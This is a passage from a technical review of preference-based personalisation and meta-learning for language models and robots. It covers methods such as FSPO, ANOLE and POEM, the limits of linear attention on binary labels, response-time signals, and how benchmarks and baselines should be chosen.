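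FB-PbRL also lost to a baseline in one of three tests with human labels. In the Pen tasks, a simulated hand turns a pen to a target position, and the labels are 100 human comparisons. With a log of human demonstrations, FB-PbRL scored 70.2 and the baseline DPPO scored 76.3. With a log from a policy that imitated people, FB-PbRL led 89.0 to 75.1. On a button-pressing task with 200 human labels, FB-PbRL succeeded 71.2% of the time, about level with the best baseline at 70.0%.

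The Pen labels contradicted the true reward in 60% of the pairs from the human demonstrations and 55% of those from the imitating policy. A robot that followed these labels would often do the wrong thing, so the high scores probably come more from good movement in the logs than from the labels. For Pen, FB-PbRL also included a term for imitating the logs, because the standard networks did badly on this task.

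Computing time depends on how many objectives share the pre-training. For the four Walker tasks, FB-PbRL took 18.5 hours to pre-train and 50 to fine-tune, while OPRL, the best baseline, took 44 hours in total. FB-PbRL passed the strongest baseline after about an hour of fine-tuning on each task, so a developer could stop much earlier and still outperform it.

### Known mixtures, with no new labels

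Sometimes the developer already knows the weights. A company might have one reward model for brevity and another for completeness, and want summaries optimised with weights of 75% and 25% respectively. *Meta-Aligner* (2026) gives the usual formula for the combined reward, $\sum_k w_k r_k$, where the weights are non-negative and sum to one. The developer then needs a policy for that mixture but no new comparisons.

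Training one policy per mixture quickly becomes impractical. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) points out that $N$ mixtures need $N$ training runs and $N$ copies of the model, and $N$ is usually much larger than the number of objectives. For example, a thousand readers with different mixtures of three objectives would need a thousand runs, while training one specialist for each objective takes only three.

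The solution to the KL-penalised objective behind DPO shows how to combine specialists. If each specialist $\pi_k$ is optimal for its own reward, with the same reference policy and the same $\beta$, the best policy for the mixture is

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \prod_k \pi_k(y \mid x)^{w_k}.$$

Suppose the brevity specialist is 20 times as likely to write a given short summary as a given long one, and the completeness specialist is one-fifth as likely to write the short one as the long one. With equal weights, the mixture is $\sqrt{20 \times 0.2} = 2$ times as likely to write the short one. With 75% of the weight on brevity, it is about 6 times as likely.

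The formula applies to whole responses, which are too numerous to enumerate, so developers approximate it by combining the specialists' scores for each next token. This requires running every specialist for every token. *Weight merging* takes less compute during generation because it averages the specialists' parameters, $\theta_w = \sum_k w_k \theta_k$, and runs only the resulting model. It matches the formula only to the extent that log-probabilities change linearly with the parameters, so it works best when the specialists have stayed close to a common starting model. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) lists both techniques among the current ways to avoid retraining. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) trains the adapters together instead of merging separately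 trained ones.

The other option is a single policy that takes the weights as an input, $\pi(y \mid x, w)$. Training draws many weightings and usually maximises the average reward across them. The average can hide weightings on which the policy performs poorly, so *Which Preferences to Train On?* trains on an adversarial distribution of weightings. A conditioned policy may also learn to write nearly the same response whatever the weights are. To discourage this, *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* rewards statistical dependence between the weights and the response, which leads to better trade-offs between objectives.

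People may find limits easier to state than weights. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) describes maximising one objective while keeping the others above chosen thresholds. A company could ask for the shortest summaries that reach a given level of completeness, without deciding what percentage weight to give each quality.

Zero-shot reinforcement learning gives robots a conditioned policy of this kind. Since the task code $z$ is an average of $B(s)\,r(s)$, the code for a mixture of rewards is the same mixture of the individual rewards' codes, apart from rescaling. When Yang and colleagues gave the plain FB method the true rewards for 10,000 recorded steps, it averaged 719.9 on Walker without fine-tuning. FB-PbRL, with 2,000 comparisons drawn from the same number of steps, averaged 699.4. On Quadruped, plain FB averaged 561.7 and FB-PbRL 826.3, though only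 FB-PbRL was fine-tuned on the task. A known reward thus removes the need for labels, but training on the task can still be worth the computation.

A reader who cannot state a mixture can still supply comparisons, and Bose and colleagues propose using the weights that LoRe estimates in these techniques. The specialists would then have to match LoRe's learned base rewards instead of named qualities such as brevity. The company would train the specialists once, and each new reader would need only a weight vector.

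## Adapting from examples without changing the model's weights

Fitting a weight vector to a new reader's labels is quick but is still a small training run. A model can skip this step by taking the labelled pairs as input, so the same weights work for every reader.

With *in-context adaptation*, the developer puts the pairs in the prompt, ahead of the post to summarise. This keeps everything the reader compared, but fifty pairs of 200-token summaries add 20,000 tokens to every request, not counting the posts they summarise. The alternative is an *encoder*, a network that reads the pairs once and turns them into a task code of perhaps only a few dozen numbers. A shared policy or reward model then takes this code as an extra input.

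Meta-training teaches the model to use this input by simulating adaptation, as MAML does, but without the inner gradient step:

$$\theta_{\text{context}} = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i L(\theta;\, Q_i \mid S_i).$$

Here $L(\theta; Q_i \mid S_i)$ is the preference loss on source reader $i$'s query pairs when the model is also given that reader's support pairs. Researchers call this *black-box meta-learning*, because the network learns its own rule for using the support pairs. The training needs no second derivatives, but a network that learns a poor rule will use a new reader's labels badly however many it gets, whereas gradient steps on those labels will usually fit them eventually.

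Two methods from 2024 applied this idea to preferences. Group Preference Optimization (GPO), by Zhao, Dang and Grover, trains a transformer to predict a group's answers to survey questions from a few of its other answers. Variational preference learning (VPL), by Poddar and colleagues, is the method that did better than LoRe and PReF on recommendation data. Its encoder produces a probability distribution over task codes, and the reward model uses a code drawn from that distribution. Singh and colleagues point out that GPO was tested on multiple-choice questions and VPL on very few artificial users, such as one who valued helpfulness and one who valued honesty. Also in 2024, *Personalized Adaptation via In-Context Preference Learning*, by Lau, Choi and colleagues, proposed a transformer that adapts in context as a user gives feedback.

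### How FSPO trains a model to read preference pairs

FSPO, short for few-shot preference optimisation, applies the in-context approach to open-ended questions. Singh and colleagues presented the final version at the ICLR conference in 2026. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a source user.
2. Write four or eight of that user's labelled pairs into the prompt.
3. Add another question that the same user has judged, without showing the label.
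4. Compute the preference loss on the two answers to that question, and update the model's weights.

In one example, the prompt shows a user who would rather take the children to a museum than go on a bar crawl. The new question asks the model to plan a five-day trip to Mexico. Training makes the model more likely to suggest a family-friendly trip to the Riviera Maya and less likely to suggest a trip for Cancún's nightlife. A user with the opposite taste produces the opposite update for the same question, so the model can satisfy both users only by using the preference pairs in the prompt.

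The loss is ordinary DPO or IPO, except that the trained policy sees the user's pairs when it assigns probabilities to the two answers.

Singh and colleagues also added an intermediate step in which the model writes a description of the user from the pairs. It then answers the question with both the pairs and the description in the prompt. To train the intermediate step, they sampled descriptions from the model and treated the one closer in meaning to the user's true description as the preferred output.

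In one example, the true user was a 53-year-old North American travel blogger who loved spontaneous adventures and dark humour. From her choices, the model described an empathetic nature lover who valued human connection more than technology or wealth. This description captured some of her concern for well-being and responsible choices, but missed her age, work and sense of humour. The user can read and correct a description like this, which is a practical advantage over a task code.

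### Inventing the source users

The invented users in the FSPO experiments belong to three datasets. In Reviews, users differ in whether they want reviews to be positive or negative, and short or long. In ELIX, named after the request to "explain like I'm five", users differ in education. In Roleplay, the hardest dataset, 1,500 users ask general questions, with 30 users for each combination of age group, region and gender.

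The answers had to vary, or the users would have had little to disagree about. Sampling repeatedly from one small model produced near-duplicates, with an average similarity of 0.94 on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Singh and colleagues instead had a model list different viewpoints on each question and write an answer from each. For a question about learning to cook, one answer might recommend videos and another a class. With several models writing the answers, the similarity fell to 0.71.

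The labels also had to be consistent. A user described only by age, region and gender might choose a vegan cake in one pair and a steakhouse in the next, so the model could not learn how one choice predicts another. When a description did not settle a choice, a language model picked an answer at random and added a sentence to the description to explain that answer. The labelling model then judged the user's pairs again with the longer description. This lowered the average entropy of the labels from 0.64 to 0.13 nats. A coin toss has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and a labeller who made the same choice about 97% of the time would have an entropy of 0.13. The labelling model also judged every pair in both orders, and Singh and colleagues discarded pairs where the order changed the result.

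### What the FSPO results show

The base model was Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small model with 3 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which an automated judge preferred each method's answer to the base model's unpersonalised one. In the Reviews and Roleplay columns, the methods that read a user's pairs were given eight pairs per user.

| Method | Reviews, trained user types | Reviews, new combinations | ELIX, easy | ELIX, hard | Roleplay |
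|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model prompted with the user's pairs | 69.1 | 59.1 | 92.4 | 81.4 | 63.2 |
| Imitation training with the pairs in the prompt, based on GPO | 65.6 | 70.7 | 91.2 | 82.9 | 62.8 |
| FSPO | 80.4 | 73.6 | 97.8 | 91.8 | 82.6 |
| FSPO with a user description | 92.3 | 84.6 | not reported | not reported | 90.3 |

FSPO scored highest in every column, but its lead varied. It was less than three points ahead of imitation training for users who combined traits that training had covered only separately, such as wanting short, negative reviews. Adding a description raised the score by 8 to 12 points in every case Singh and colleagues tested.

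In the Roleplay experiment, VPL scored 67.3%. The base model scored 90.9% when the prompt contained the user's true description, only 0.6 points more than FSPO with its own description. Plain IPO scored 72.4%. It was presumably trained the same way as FSPO but without a user's pairs in the prompt, which would make it the multitask baseline. If so, about two-thirds of FSPO's 32.6-point gain over the base model came from ordinary preference training on the synthetic data, and the remaining ten points came from having the user's pairs in the prompt.

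The number of pairs in the prompt matters for the same reason. FSPO scored 65.7% with one pair, 69.3% with two, 72.1% with four and 82.6% with eight. With four pairs or fewer, it did no better than plain IPO, which uses no pairs in the prompt.

Singh and colleagues then recruited 50 people across continents. Each labelled some pairs for the prompt, then compared answers to 11 new questions. FSPO's answers won 68.2% of the time against the base model and 72.3% against a model trained to imitate answers from the synthetic dataset. Real people therefore preferred a model trained on invented users. The study did not compare FSPO with plain IPO, so it is less clear how much of this preference was due to personalisation. A direct test would be to show people answers based on another participant's pairs. If those answers did just as well, the personal pairs would have contributed nothing.

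### How far plain prompting gets

A developer can put a reader's preference pairs into the prompt of an existing model without any meta-training. This works to some extent because models already learn to continue patterns during pretraining on text. In the FSPO experiments, it worked well on the easy ELIX dataset, where users had one of five education levels, but poorly on Roleplay.

On Roleplay, the same small model scored 63.2% with eight pairs and 90.9% with the user's true description, which suggests that it could follow a description but couldn't work one out from the pairs. A stronger model may be much better at inferring the description, so FSPO's 19-point lead over prompting applies only to a model of this size. *Towards Natural Personalization (2026)* tests related abilities in much larger models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but its users reveal their preferences through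 direct statements, passing remarks, writing style and feedback during long conversations rather than through labelled pairs.

In *PRISM-X (2026)*, putting information about the user into the system prompt lowered the odds that real users would choose the model's answer by 20% compared with the generic model (95% confidence interval 8% to 30%). The prompted models wrote shorter answers, which people penalised heavily, so the problem may have been length rather than poor personalisation.

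Fine-tuned models did better in the same study. One that received ten learned vectors per user, inserted into its input like words, was 1.7 times as likely as the base model to rank first. Another, fine-tuned on varied human feedback but not tailored to individuals, was 1.6 times as likely. The difference between the two just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. As with FSPO, most of the gain came from general preference training.

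A system can also use comparisons to choose between ready-made prompts. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, 2026) uses six prompts, each describing a different persona for the model. For every question, the system shows answers from two of them, and the user's choice influences which two it tries next. Earlier users' sessions provide a prior, an estimate of what a new user will like before they make any comparisons. Puech measures regret, the total amount by which both displayed answers fall short of the user's best available one. Compared with showing random pairs, the method removed 44–48% of the avoidable regret for students and topics not used to develop it. A user whose taste matches none of the six personas would gain less.

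Prompted language models can also help train robots. In *ICPL*, Yu has a language model write reward functions as code. A person compares the resulting behaviours, and the model revises the code with those preferences in its prompt. On nine simulated control tasks, this method performed as well or better with less than a thirtieth as many queries. The language model's weights stay fixed, but the robot has to learn a new policy whenever the reward code changes, so adaptation still takes a lot of computation.

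### Finding a robot's task code from ten answers

A robot policy that takes a task code can switch to a new objective without that retraining. The difficulty is finding the right code from comparisons. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation*, treated this as a guessing game in which some of the answers may be wrong. Their method, ANOLE, has four steps:

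1. Train a shared policy on many source tasks with their true rewards, and learn a task code for each. Also train a predictor that takes a code and two recordings of movement and predicts which recording a person with that objective would prefer.
2. For a new task, draw a pool of candidate codes.
3. Show the person two recordings, and check which candidates predicted the answer. Repeat this ten times.
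4. Run the policy with the candidate that made the fewest wrong predictions.

If the person always answered correctly, the best strategy would be to choose recordings that split the remaining candidate codes in half, then discard the half that disagreed with the answer. But a single wrong answer would permanently eliminate the correct code.

ANOLE therefore keeps candidates that have made a few wrong predictions and gives them less weight. Suppose that up to $E$ of the person's answers may be mistakes, that $n$ questions remain, and that a candidate has made $e$ wrong predictions so far. Its weight, called Berlekamp's volume, is

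$$\sum_{\ell=0}^{E-e} \binom{n}{\ell},$$

which counts the possible sequences of future answers that would keep the candidate within the allowed number of mistakes. With $E = 2$ and three questions left, a candidate with no wrong predictions has a weight of $1 + 3 + 3 = 7$. One wrong prediction lowers the weight to 4, two lower it to 1, and three eliminate the candidate. ANOLE picks the question that divides the total weight most evenly between the two possible answers.

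Ren and colleagues tested ANOLE on six simulated running and walking benchmarks, where the target was a speed, direction or location. A program answered ten questions per task and gave the wrong answer 20% of the time. ANOLE clearly beat the strategy that discards a candidate after one wrong prediction. When the program made no errors, the two methods did equally well.

Ren and colleagues also tried an encoder, a recurrent network that read the ordered pairs and produced a task code. It did worse than the candidate search, even when the search used random questions. They suggest that the encoder could not extract enough information from binary answers. The search has an advantage because it checks every candidate against every label, while an encoder has to learn this checking from its training data.

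In a small test with human answers, the error rate was 6.2%, well below the simulated 20%. ANOLE assumes that the new task changes only the objective. If the robot's body or the floor also changed, the policy might perform badly even with the right code.

### POEM: placing similar objectives close together

ANOLE needs a separate network to predict preferences from a task code. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Adaptation from Human Feedback via Preference-Order-Preserving Task Embedding* (Xu and Zhu, 2025) introduces POEM, which instead arranges the codes so that the distances between them predict preferences. POEM trains an encoder that computes a code from a source task's data. This encoder can't take human comparisons as input, so POEM has to infer a new task's code in another way.

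The codes must satisfy a simple condition. For any three tasks with codes $z_0$, $z_1$ and $z_2$,

$$S(z_0, z_1) \ge S(z_0, z_2) \iff \text{task 1's best policy does at least as well on task 0 as task 2's},$$

where $S$ measures similarity. Xu and Zhu prove that an encoder with this property exists. They train theirs with a Bradley–Terry loss in which similarity takes the place of reward, along with losses for reconstructing each task's reward, recovering its best policy and keeping the codes close to a normal distribution.

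Suppose the new objective is to run at a particular speed. The robot runs once with the code for 2 metres per second and once with the code for 6. If the person prefers the faster run, the target is probably closer to 6 than to 2, so POEM can discard codes for speeds below 4. It then chooses the next two codes so that either answer eliminates as many remaining codes as possible.

The convergence theorem shows what errors do to this search. After $k$ answers, the probability density at the correct code is at least its initial value divided by

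$$C_1 \Big(\frac{1}{2}\Big)^k + C_2 \log\frac{1+2\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon},$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants and $\epsilon$ bounds the person's error. Ten answers shrink the first term by a factor of about 1,000. The second term doesn't depend on $k$, so the bound stops improving once this term dominates. With no errors it is zero, and the search converges on the correct code.

Xu and Zhu tested POEM with up to ten queries on three simulated running and walking benchmarks and on ML10, a Meta-World benchmark with different robot-arm tasks. They report substantial improvements over the baselines. As with ANOLE, the query count covers only adaptation to the new task, because meta-training used the source tasks' rewards.

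*Latent Embedding Adaptation for Human Preference Alignment in Diffusion Planners*, by Ng, Chen and colleagues, uses a similar code for planning movement. The model is pretrained on a large log without rewards. The code represents one user's preferences and steers the model towards them.

### In-context learning for control, without rewards

In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, Dong, He and colleagues (2026) remove rewards from meta-training as well. Their transformer policy receives the current state and a set of comparisons from the task, and outputs an action. They study step-level feedback, where each label marks the better of two actions in a given state, and trajectory-level feedback, where one label marks the better of two complete recordings.

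For step-level feedback, they adapt the DPO loss. The reference policy chooses every action with equal probability, so its terms cancel, leaving

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log \pi_\theta(a^+ \mid s, D) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(a^- \mid s, D)\big]\Big),$$

where $D$ is the set of comparisons in the context, and $a^+$ and $a^-$ are the preferred and rejected actions. The factor $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, so raising the probability of the preferred action counts for more than lowering that of the rejected one. Otherwise, the policy could reduce the loss by moving probability from the rejected action to other poor actions. Dong and colleagues call this method in-context preference optimisation (ICPO).

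A label that compares whole trajectories doesn't show which steps made one better. A second transformer is therefore trained to estimate a reward for each step from the comparisons in its context, so that each trajectory's total agrees with the labels. An existing method for in-context reinforcement learning then uses these estimated rewards. Both transformers' weights stay fixed at deployment.

The tests used new goals in DarkRoom, where an agent has 100 steps to find an unmarked goal on a grid, and in a Meta-World task where a robot arm reaches for a point. The main comparison was with the Decision Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which receives rewards and learns from examples of the best action. DPT did best in DarkRoom, although the preference-based methods matched it when the context contained good behaviour. On the reaching task with step-level feedback, ICPO consistently beat DPT. The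 preference-based methods did worse with trajectory-level feedback, but still clearly beat soft actor-critic (SAC), which learned each reaching task from scratch over 1,000 episodes with the true reward.

At deployment, the preference-based methods used at most three recorded trajectories with preference labels, but each trajectory can contain many labels. With step-level feedback, one DarkRoom trajectory contains 100 comparisons, so three could contain 300.

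The step-level labels are also very informative, because a program generated them by comparing the actions' long-run value under the best policy. Each label therefore gives some information about the route to the goal, which the reward for a single step may not do. A person could give such labels only if they already knew which movements lead to the goal.

With trajectory-level feedback, a context of two recordings carries only one label, so most of the information about the goal must come from the recordings. In the reaching experiment, the recordings came from policies partly trained on the same task, so they would often have shown movement towards the target. Such recordings would not be available for an objective that no existing policy serves.

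### Do binary labels make in-context adaptation impossible?

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) argue in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that in-context adaptation to people unlike the source users is "fundamentally impossible" from binary labels alone, even with expressive transformers and unlimited data. But their theorem covers only a simplified transformer with a single layer of linear attention.

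The reward is a weighted sum of known features, as in LoRe and PReF. Let $\Delta_j$ be the difference in features between the two outputs in pair $j$, and let $z_j$ be $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the choice. The linear-attention layer reduces the person's $M$ labels to one average and multiplies it by a fixed matrix $U$, so its estimate of the reward weights is

$$\hat\theta = U^\top \hat\mu, \qquad \hat\mu = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} z_j \Delta_j.$$

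With unlimited labels from a person whose true weights are $\theta$, the Bradley–Terry model implies that this average approaches

$$\mu(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\tanh\Big(\tfrac12 \Delta^\top\theta\Big)\Delta\Big].$$

The function $\tanh$ rises from $-1$ to $1$ and flattens at both ends. No fixed matrix can invert it for every $\theta$, so the layer's estimates will be wrong for some people however many labels it receives.

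A single feature is enough to show the problem. Suppose the two outputs always differ by $+1$ or $-1$, so that $\mu(\theta) = \tanh(\theta/2)$. For a source user with a weight of 1, the average is 0.462, and the layer must multiply it by 2.164 to get back to 1. A new user with a weight of 3 produces an average of 0.905, which the layer reads as

$$2.164 \times 0.905 = 1.96.$$

The layer then predicts that this user will choose the better output with probability $\sigma(1.96) = 0.876$, while the true probability is $\sigma(3) = 0.953$. Since the average can't exceed 1, the layer can't predict a preference stronger than 0.897 for any user.

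The layer still ranks the outputs correctly with one feature, but may not with two. Suppose the same distortion affects each feature separately, and the new user's weights are 3 and 1, which the layer estimates as 1.96 and 1. One summary is better than the other by 1 unit on the first feature and worse by 2.5 on the second. Its true reward is higher by $3 - 2.5 = 0.5$, but the layer computes $1.96 - 2.5 = -0.54$ and predicts the wrong choice.

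The labels themselves contain the right answer. In the one-feature example, a non-linear decoder can invert the curve:

$$\theta = \log\frac{1+\mu}{1-\mu} = \log\frac{1.905}{0.095} = 3.$$

Logistic regression on the new user's pairs also gives 3, because that is the weight at which the model predicts a 95.3% choice rate. The same holds for any number of features if the pairs vary in every direction, because $\mu(\theta)$ is then the gradient of a strictly convex function, and two different sets of weights cannot produce the same average. The limit therefore comes from the single linear layer, not from binary labels.

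A single label shows only which output is better, not by how much, and Sun and colleagues give this as the reason for the failure. But many labels together do show the strength of the preference, because under the Bradley–Terry model people sometimes choose the output with the lower reward, and they do so less often when the difference in reward is larger.

This information is hard to extract from only a few labels. In the example, a user with a weight of 3 has a 68% chance of making the expected choice in all eight comparisons. A weight of 5 or 10 would fit those labels at least as well. Extra information about the strength of a preference can therefore help in practice, even though it isn't necessary in principle.

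### Using response times

The extra information that Sun and colleagues propose is how long a person takes to choose. They rely on the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence for one option builds up, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold. A larger reward difference makes the evidence build up faster, so strong preferences lead to quick choices. For a reward difference $d$, the model gives

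$$\mathbb{E}[z] = \tanh\Big(\frac d2\Big), \qquad \mathbb{E}[t] = \frac{1}{2d}\tanh\Big(\frac d2\Big), \qquad \frac{\mathbb{E}[z]}{\mathbb{E}[t]} = 2d.$$

Dividing the average choice by the average time gives a ratio that grows linearly with the difference. With a difference of 1, the averages are 0.462 and 0.231, and their ratio is 2. With a difference of 3, they are 0.905 and 0.151, and the ratio is 6. A linear layer can therefore use this ratio correctly for any user.

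However, the averages are a problem for personalisation. The proof assumes that $K$ people with exactly the same reward function answer each question, and one term in the error bound shrinks only as $K$ grows. A single new reader answers each question once, so $K$ stays at 1 and that term can't shrink.

Sun and colleagues tested the idea with linear attention and with GPT-2, a standard transformer with 124 million parameters. The source users' weights came from two clusters. The table shows how often the models correctly predicted the choices of new users from those clusters and from a third cluster absent from training.

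| Model and input | Familiar clusters | New cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention, choices only | 93.6% | 78.3% |
| Linear attention, choices and times | 87.8% | 89.1% |
| GPT-2, choices only | 92.5% | 69.4% |
| GPT-2, choices and times | 90.5% | 87.5% |

Response times raised accuracy on the new cluster by 11 points for linear attention and 18 for GPT-2, but lowered it on familiar clusters by 6 and 2 points. Sun and colleagues take GPT-2's results as evidence that the problem is not limited to simple models. But the theorem does not apply to GPT-2, which is non-linear, and GPT-2 did worse than linear attention on the new cluster when given choices alone. Its poor result there looks more like an ordinary failure to generalise beyond the training data. A logistic regression fitted to each new user's choices would help distinguish the two explanations, because it uses no data from source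 users.

They also used real data from 42 people who each made 60 to 200 choices between two pairs of foods, knowing they would get one food at random from the pair they chose. GPT-2 learned from most of the participants and then predicted the choices of a group it had not seen. Adding response times raised its accuracy for the new group from 58.1% to 60.5% with four example choices, and from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16.

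People can compare two foods quickly, but two summaries take time to read, and longer summaries delay the choice however strong the preference is. A company would have to separate reading time from decision time before using response times in this way, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times can be hard to measure reliably outside an experiment.

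## How to compare the two fairly: benchmarks, baselines and label counts

Published scores rarely show whether target-only fitting or meta-training would work better for a new reader. Researchers usually test offline methods on the objective that supplied the labels, but they test meta-learners on objectives left out of training. For example, OPRIDE and ANOLE both need about ten answers from a person, but OPRIDE also had a log with 50 noisy demonstrations of the test task, and ANOLE had a policy meta-trained on many related tasks with their true rewards. A difference between their scores would reflect those extra data as much as the methods.

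### What the control benchmarks can test

D4RL is a public collection of recorded movement for offline reinforcement learning. It has several logs for each simulated body, ranging from random movement to expert control, with the true reward of every step. A developer can hide the rewards from the learner, have a program use them to label which of two recordings is better, and measure how much performance a method recovers from those labels. But each running body has only one objective, moving forward quickly, so D4RL suits target-only methods and gives a meta-learner few source objectives.

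Meta-World is more useful for comparing the two approaches because the same robot arm is used for many tasks. Its largest meta-learning split has 45 training tasks and five test tasks. Researchers were still using Meta-World in 2026 for offline methods such as OPRIDE and in-context methods such as ICPO.

The DeepMind Control Suite has several objectives for each body, such as walking, running and flipping for a two-legged walker. Yang and colleagues tested FB-PbRL on it in 2026 using exploratory logs that contained little to imitate, so a high score is better evidence that the labels helped. They avoided D4RL's running tasks because offline learners can do well on some of them without a correct reward. Their version of the suite has only four tasks per body, which is too few source objectives for meta-training.

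### The survival instinct

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained five offline algorithms on 15 D4RL datasets and 15 Meta-World tasks after replacing the true reward with zero, random numbers or its negative. On D4RL's hopper, a one-legged robot that has to move forward without falling, policies trained on wrong rewards often beat the policy that had collected the training data, and sometimes beat policies trained on the true reward.

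The explanation has four parts:

1. An offline algorithm can't try out unfamiliar movements, so it assumes that they end badly. Researchers call this assumption pessimism.
2. Recording stops when the hopper falls, so the log has no data on what happens after a fall.
3. If every recorded reward is zero, behaviour that stays within the log is worth zero, and behaviour that leaves it is worth less.
4. The policy therefore learns to stay upright, and in these logs the hoppers that stayed up longest also earned the most true reward.

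Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct. It produces a good policy only if most ways of staying within the data are good. The recorded runs of the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, all last 1,000 steps, so survival doesn't distinguish good running from bad. Training on these runs with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. Learning from data that mixed many different policies also required a more accurate reward.

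The scores in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), which extends the earlier study by Shin and colleagues, show how much the effect varies between tasks. All the trained policies in this table used the same offline algorithm.

| D4RL task | True reward | Constant reward | Zero reward | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 |
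| Medium maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |
| Half-cheetah, random log | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | −285.8 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-quality log | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | −285.8 |
| Hopper, medium-quality log | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 |

On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100, policies trained on actively chosen comparisons scored 93.5 in the small maze and 93.6 on the hopper. Policies trained on a constant reward, which carries no information about the task, scored 13 in the maze and 104 on the hopper, so only the maze result is evidence that the labels helped.

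The half-cheetah's high score with a constant reward comes mostly from imitating a fairly good log.

Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a control, and summarise the result as

$$\text{data bias} = \frac{J^*}{\max\{J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{negated}}),\, 0\}},$$

where $J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible return and the other terms are the true returns of policies trained on each wrong reward. If $J^*$ is 100 and the worst of the three policies earns 80, the bias is 5. If the worst earns 20, the bias is 1.25, and the reward matters much more.

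For preference learning, the matching controls are a run with zero reward and a run with every label reversed. They are worth including on Meta-World too, because the two most pessimistic algorithms, when trained with wrong rewards, did at least as well as imitation on many of its tasks. The logs for each task contained ten scripted demonstrations and 100 noisy versions of them.

### Scripted and human labels

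Most control studies use a *scripted teacher*, a program that compares the true rewards of two clips. It can label thousands of pairs, so testing many label budgets is practical. The developer can also choose its error rate. Yang and colleagues also programmed theirs to label a pair as a tie when the rewards were close.

A scripted teacher doesn't reproduce how people misread or disagree about clips, but people who label clips may want something that the benchmark's reward doesn't measure. In the Pen dataset, for instance, human labels contradicted the reward in more than half the pairs. If those labels express a real preference, scoring the policy by the reward penalises it for doing what people asked. A study with human labels should therefore also ask the same people to compare the final behaviour.

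### Language-model benchmarks

General win-rate tests such as AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard use a fixed set of prompts and an automatic judge. *PRISM-X* describes language-model judges as standard practice in 2026. These tests suit comparisons of DPO with SimPO, where both methods aim for one general standard of quality. But they can't measure adaptation, because they don't include a new reader with different tastes.

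Testing adaptation requires knowing who gave each label. PRISM records this for 68,371 ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Each person wrote prompts, rated answers from up to four models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and continued the conversation with the highest-rated model. The answers came from 21 models available in 2023, which were instructed to stay under 50 words.

PRISM was still in use in November 2026, when *PEARL* (2026) described it as the only public dataset that combines persistent user identifiers, preference profiles, numerical ratings and several candidate answers. But studies select different parts of it:

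- Cai and colleagues kept 1,287 users, with an average of six dialogues each.
- *EXACT* (2026) sampled ten users with about 20 preference pairs each.
- *PEARL* kept only prompts with four answers and clearly different ratings, which was 18.5% of the interactions.

These choices make results hard to compare. Dropping near-ties removes the hardest pairs, so accuracy should rise. With ten users there are at most about 200 pairs to test on, so an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of at least 3.5 points.

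PRISM's label counts are also ambiguous. Four rated answers give six pairs, but four answers can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a ranking carries at most 4.6 bits of information, while six separate yes-or-no judgements could carry six. A study should report both the number of prompts a person judged and the number of pairs made from them.

PRISM users wrote their own prompts, which further complicates the comparison. If people who ask about religion tend to want different answers from people who ask about travel, a model trained on everyone's labels can learn preferences by topic. It may then appear to adapt to individuals without using any information about them.

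The Reddit TL;DR summaries have the opposite strengths. After removing annotators with fewer than 50 labels, Cai and colleagues had 40 people with about 3,750 pairs each. That is enough pairs to measure one person's results at many label counts, but only 20 people were left to serve as new users. *EXACT* also used this dataset in 2026, but sampled ten annotators with between 20 and 100 pairs, so the two studies probably describe different groups of people.

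Community Alignment, a newer dataset described in *PRISM-X*, has 233,000 comparisons in several languages from representative samples in five countries. It could support tests that hold out a whole country or language.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), another new benchmark, measures something narrower. It contains 2,830 pairs in which one answer follows a person's stated criteria and the other deliberately avoids them. The best reward model reached 75.9% on one of three topics. But the main test withheld the person's profile, so this score doesn't measure how well a model uses information about someone. The preferred answers were also somewhat better in general, with human graders giving them 4.9 or more out of 5 for helpfulness in most topics, against 4.3 to 4.6 for the rejected ones. The benchmark has only one question per person, so it can't test whether more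 labels help.

*YNTP-100* (Ding and Ito, 2025) contains conversations that 100 people had with an automated system over five days, in English, Japanese or Chinese. The task is to predict their replies on the fifth day. Researchers can use it to compare prompting with fine-tuning, but the participants supply their own words instead of preference pairs.

### Why a multitask baseline is necessary

Two studies from 2022 and 2023 showed how much of a meta-learner's advantage an ordinary multitask model can match.

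*On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Mandi, Abbeel and James, 2022) compared multitask pre-training with three meta-learners. One was Reptile, a simpler relative of first-order MAML. The other two adapted without changing their weights, one by encoding recent experience and the other by using a recurrent network's memory. The multitask policy was trained on all source tasks together, then fine-tuned on the new task with ordinary reinforcement learning.

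| Benchmark | Source tasks | New tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procgen, one video game | 100 to 10,000 levels | 20 levels | Multitask training adapted best |
| RLBench, a robot arm | 10 tasks | One held-out task at a time, five in total | Multitask training and Reptile were about equal |
| Atari | Up to 10 games | 5 games | Training from scratch was competitive with every method |

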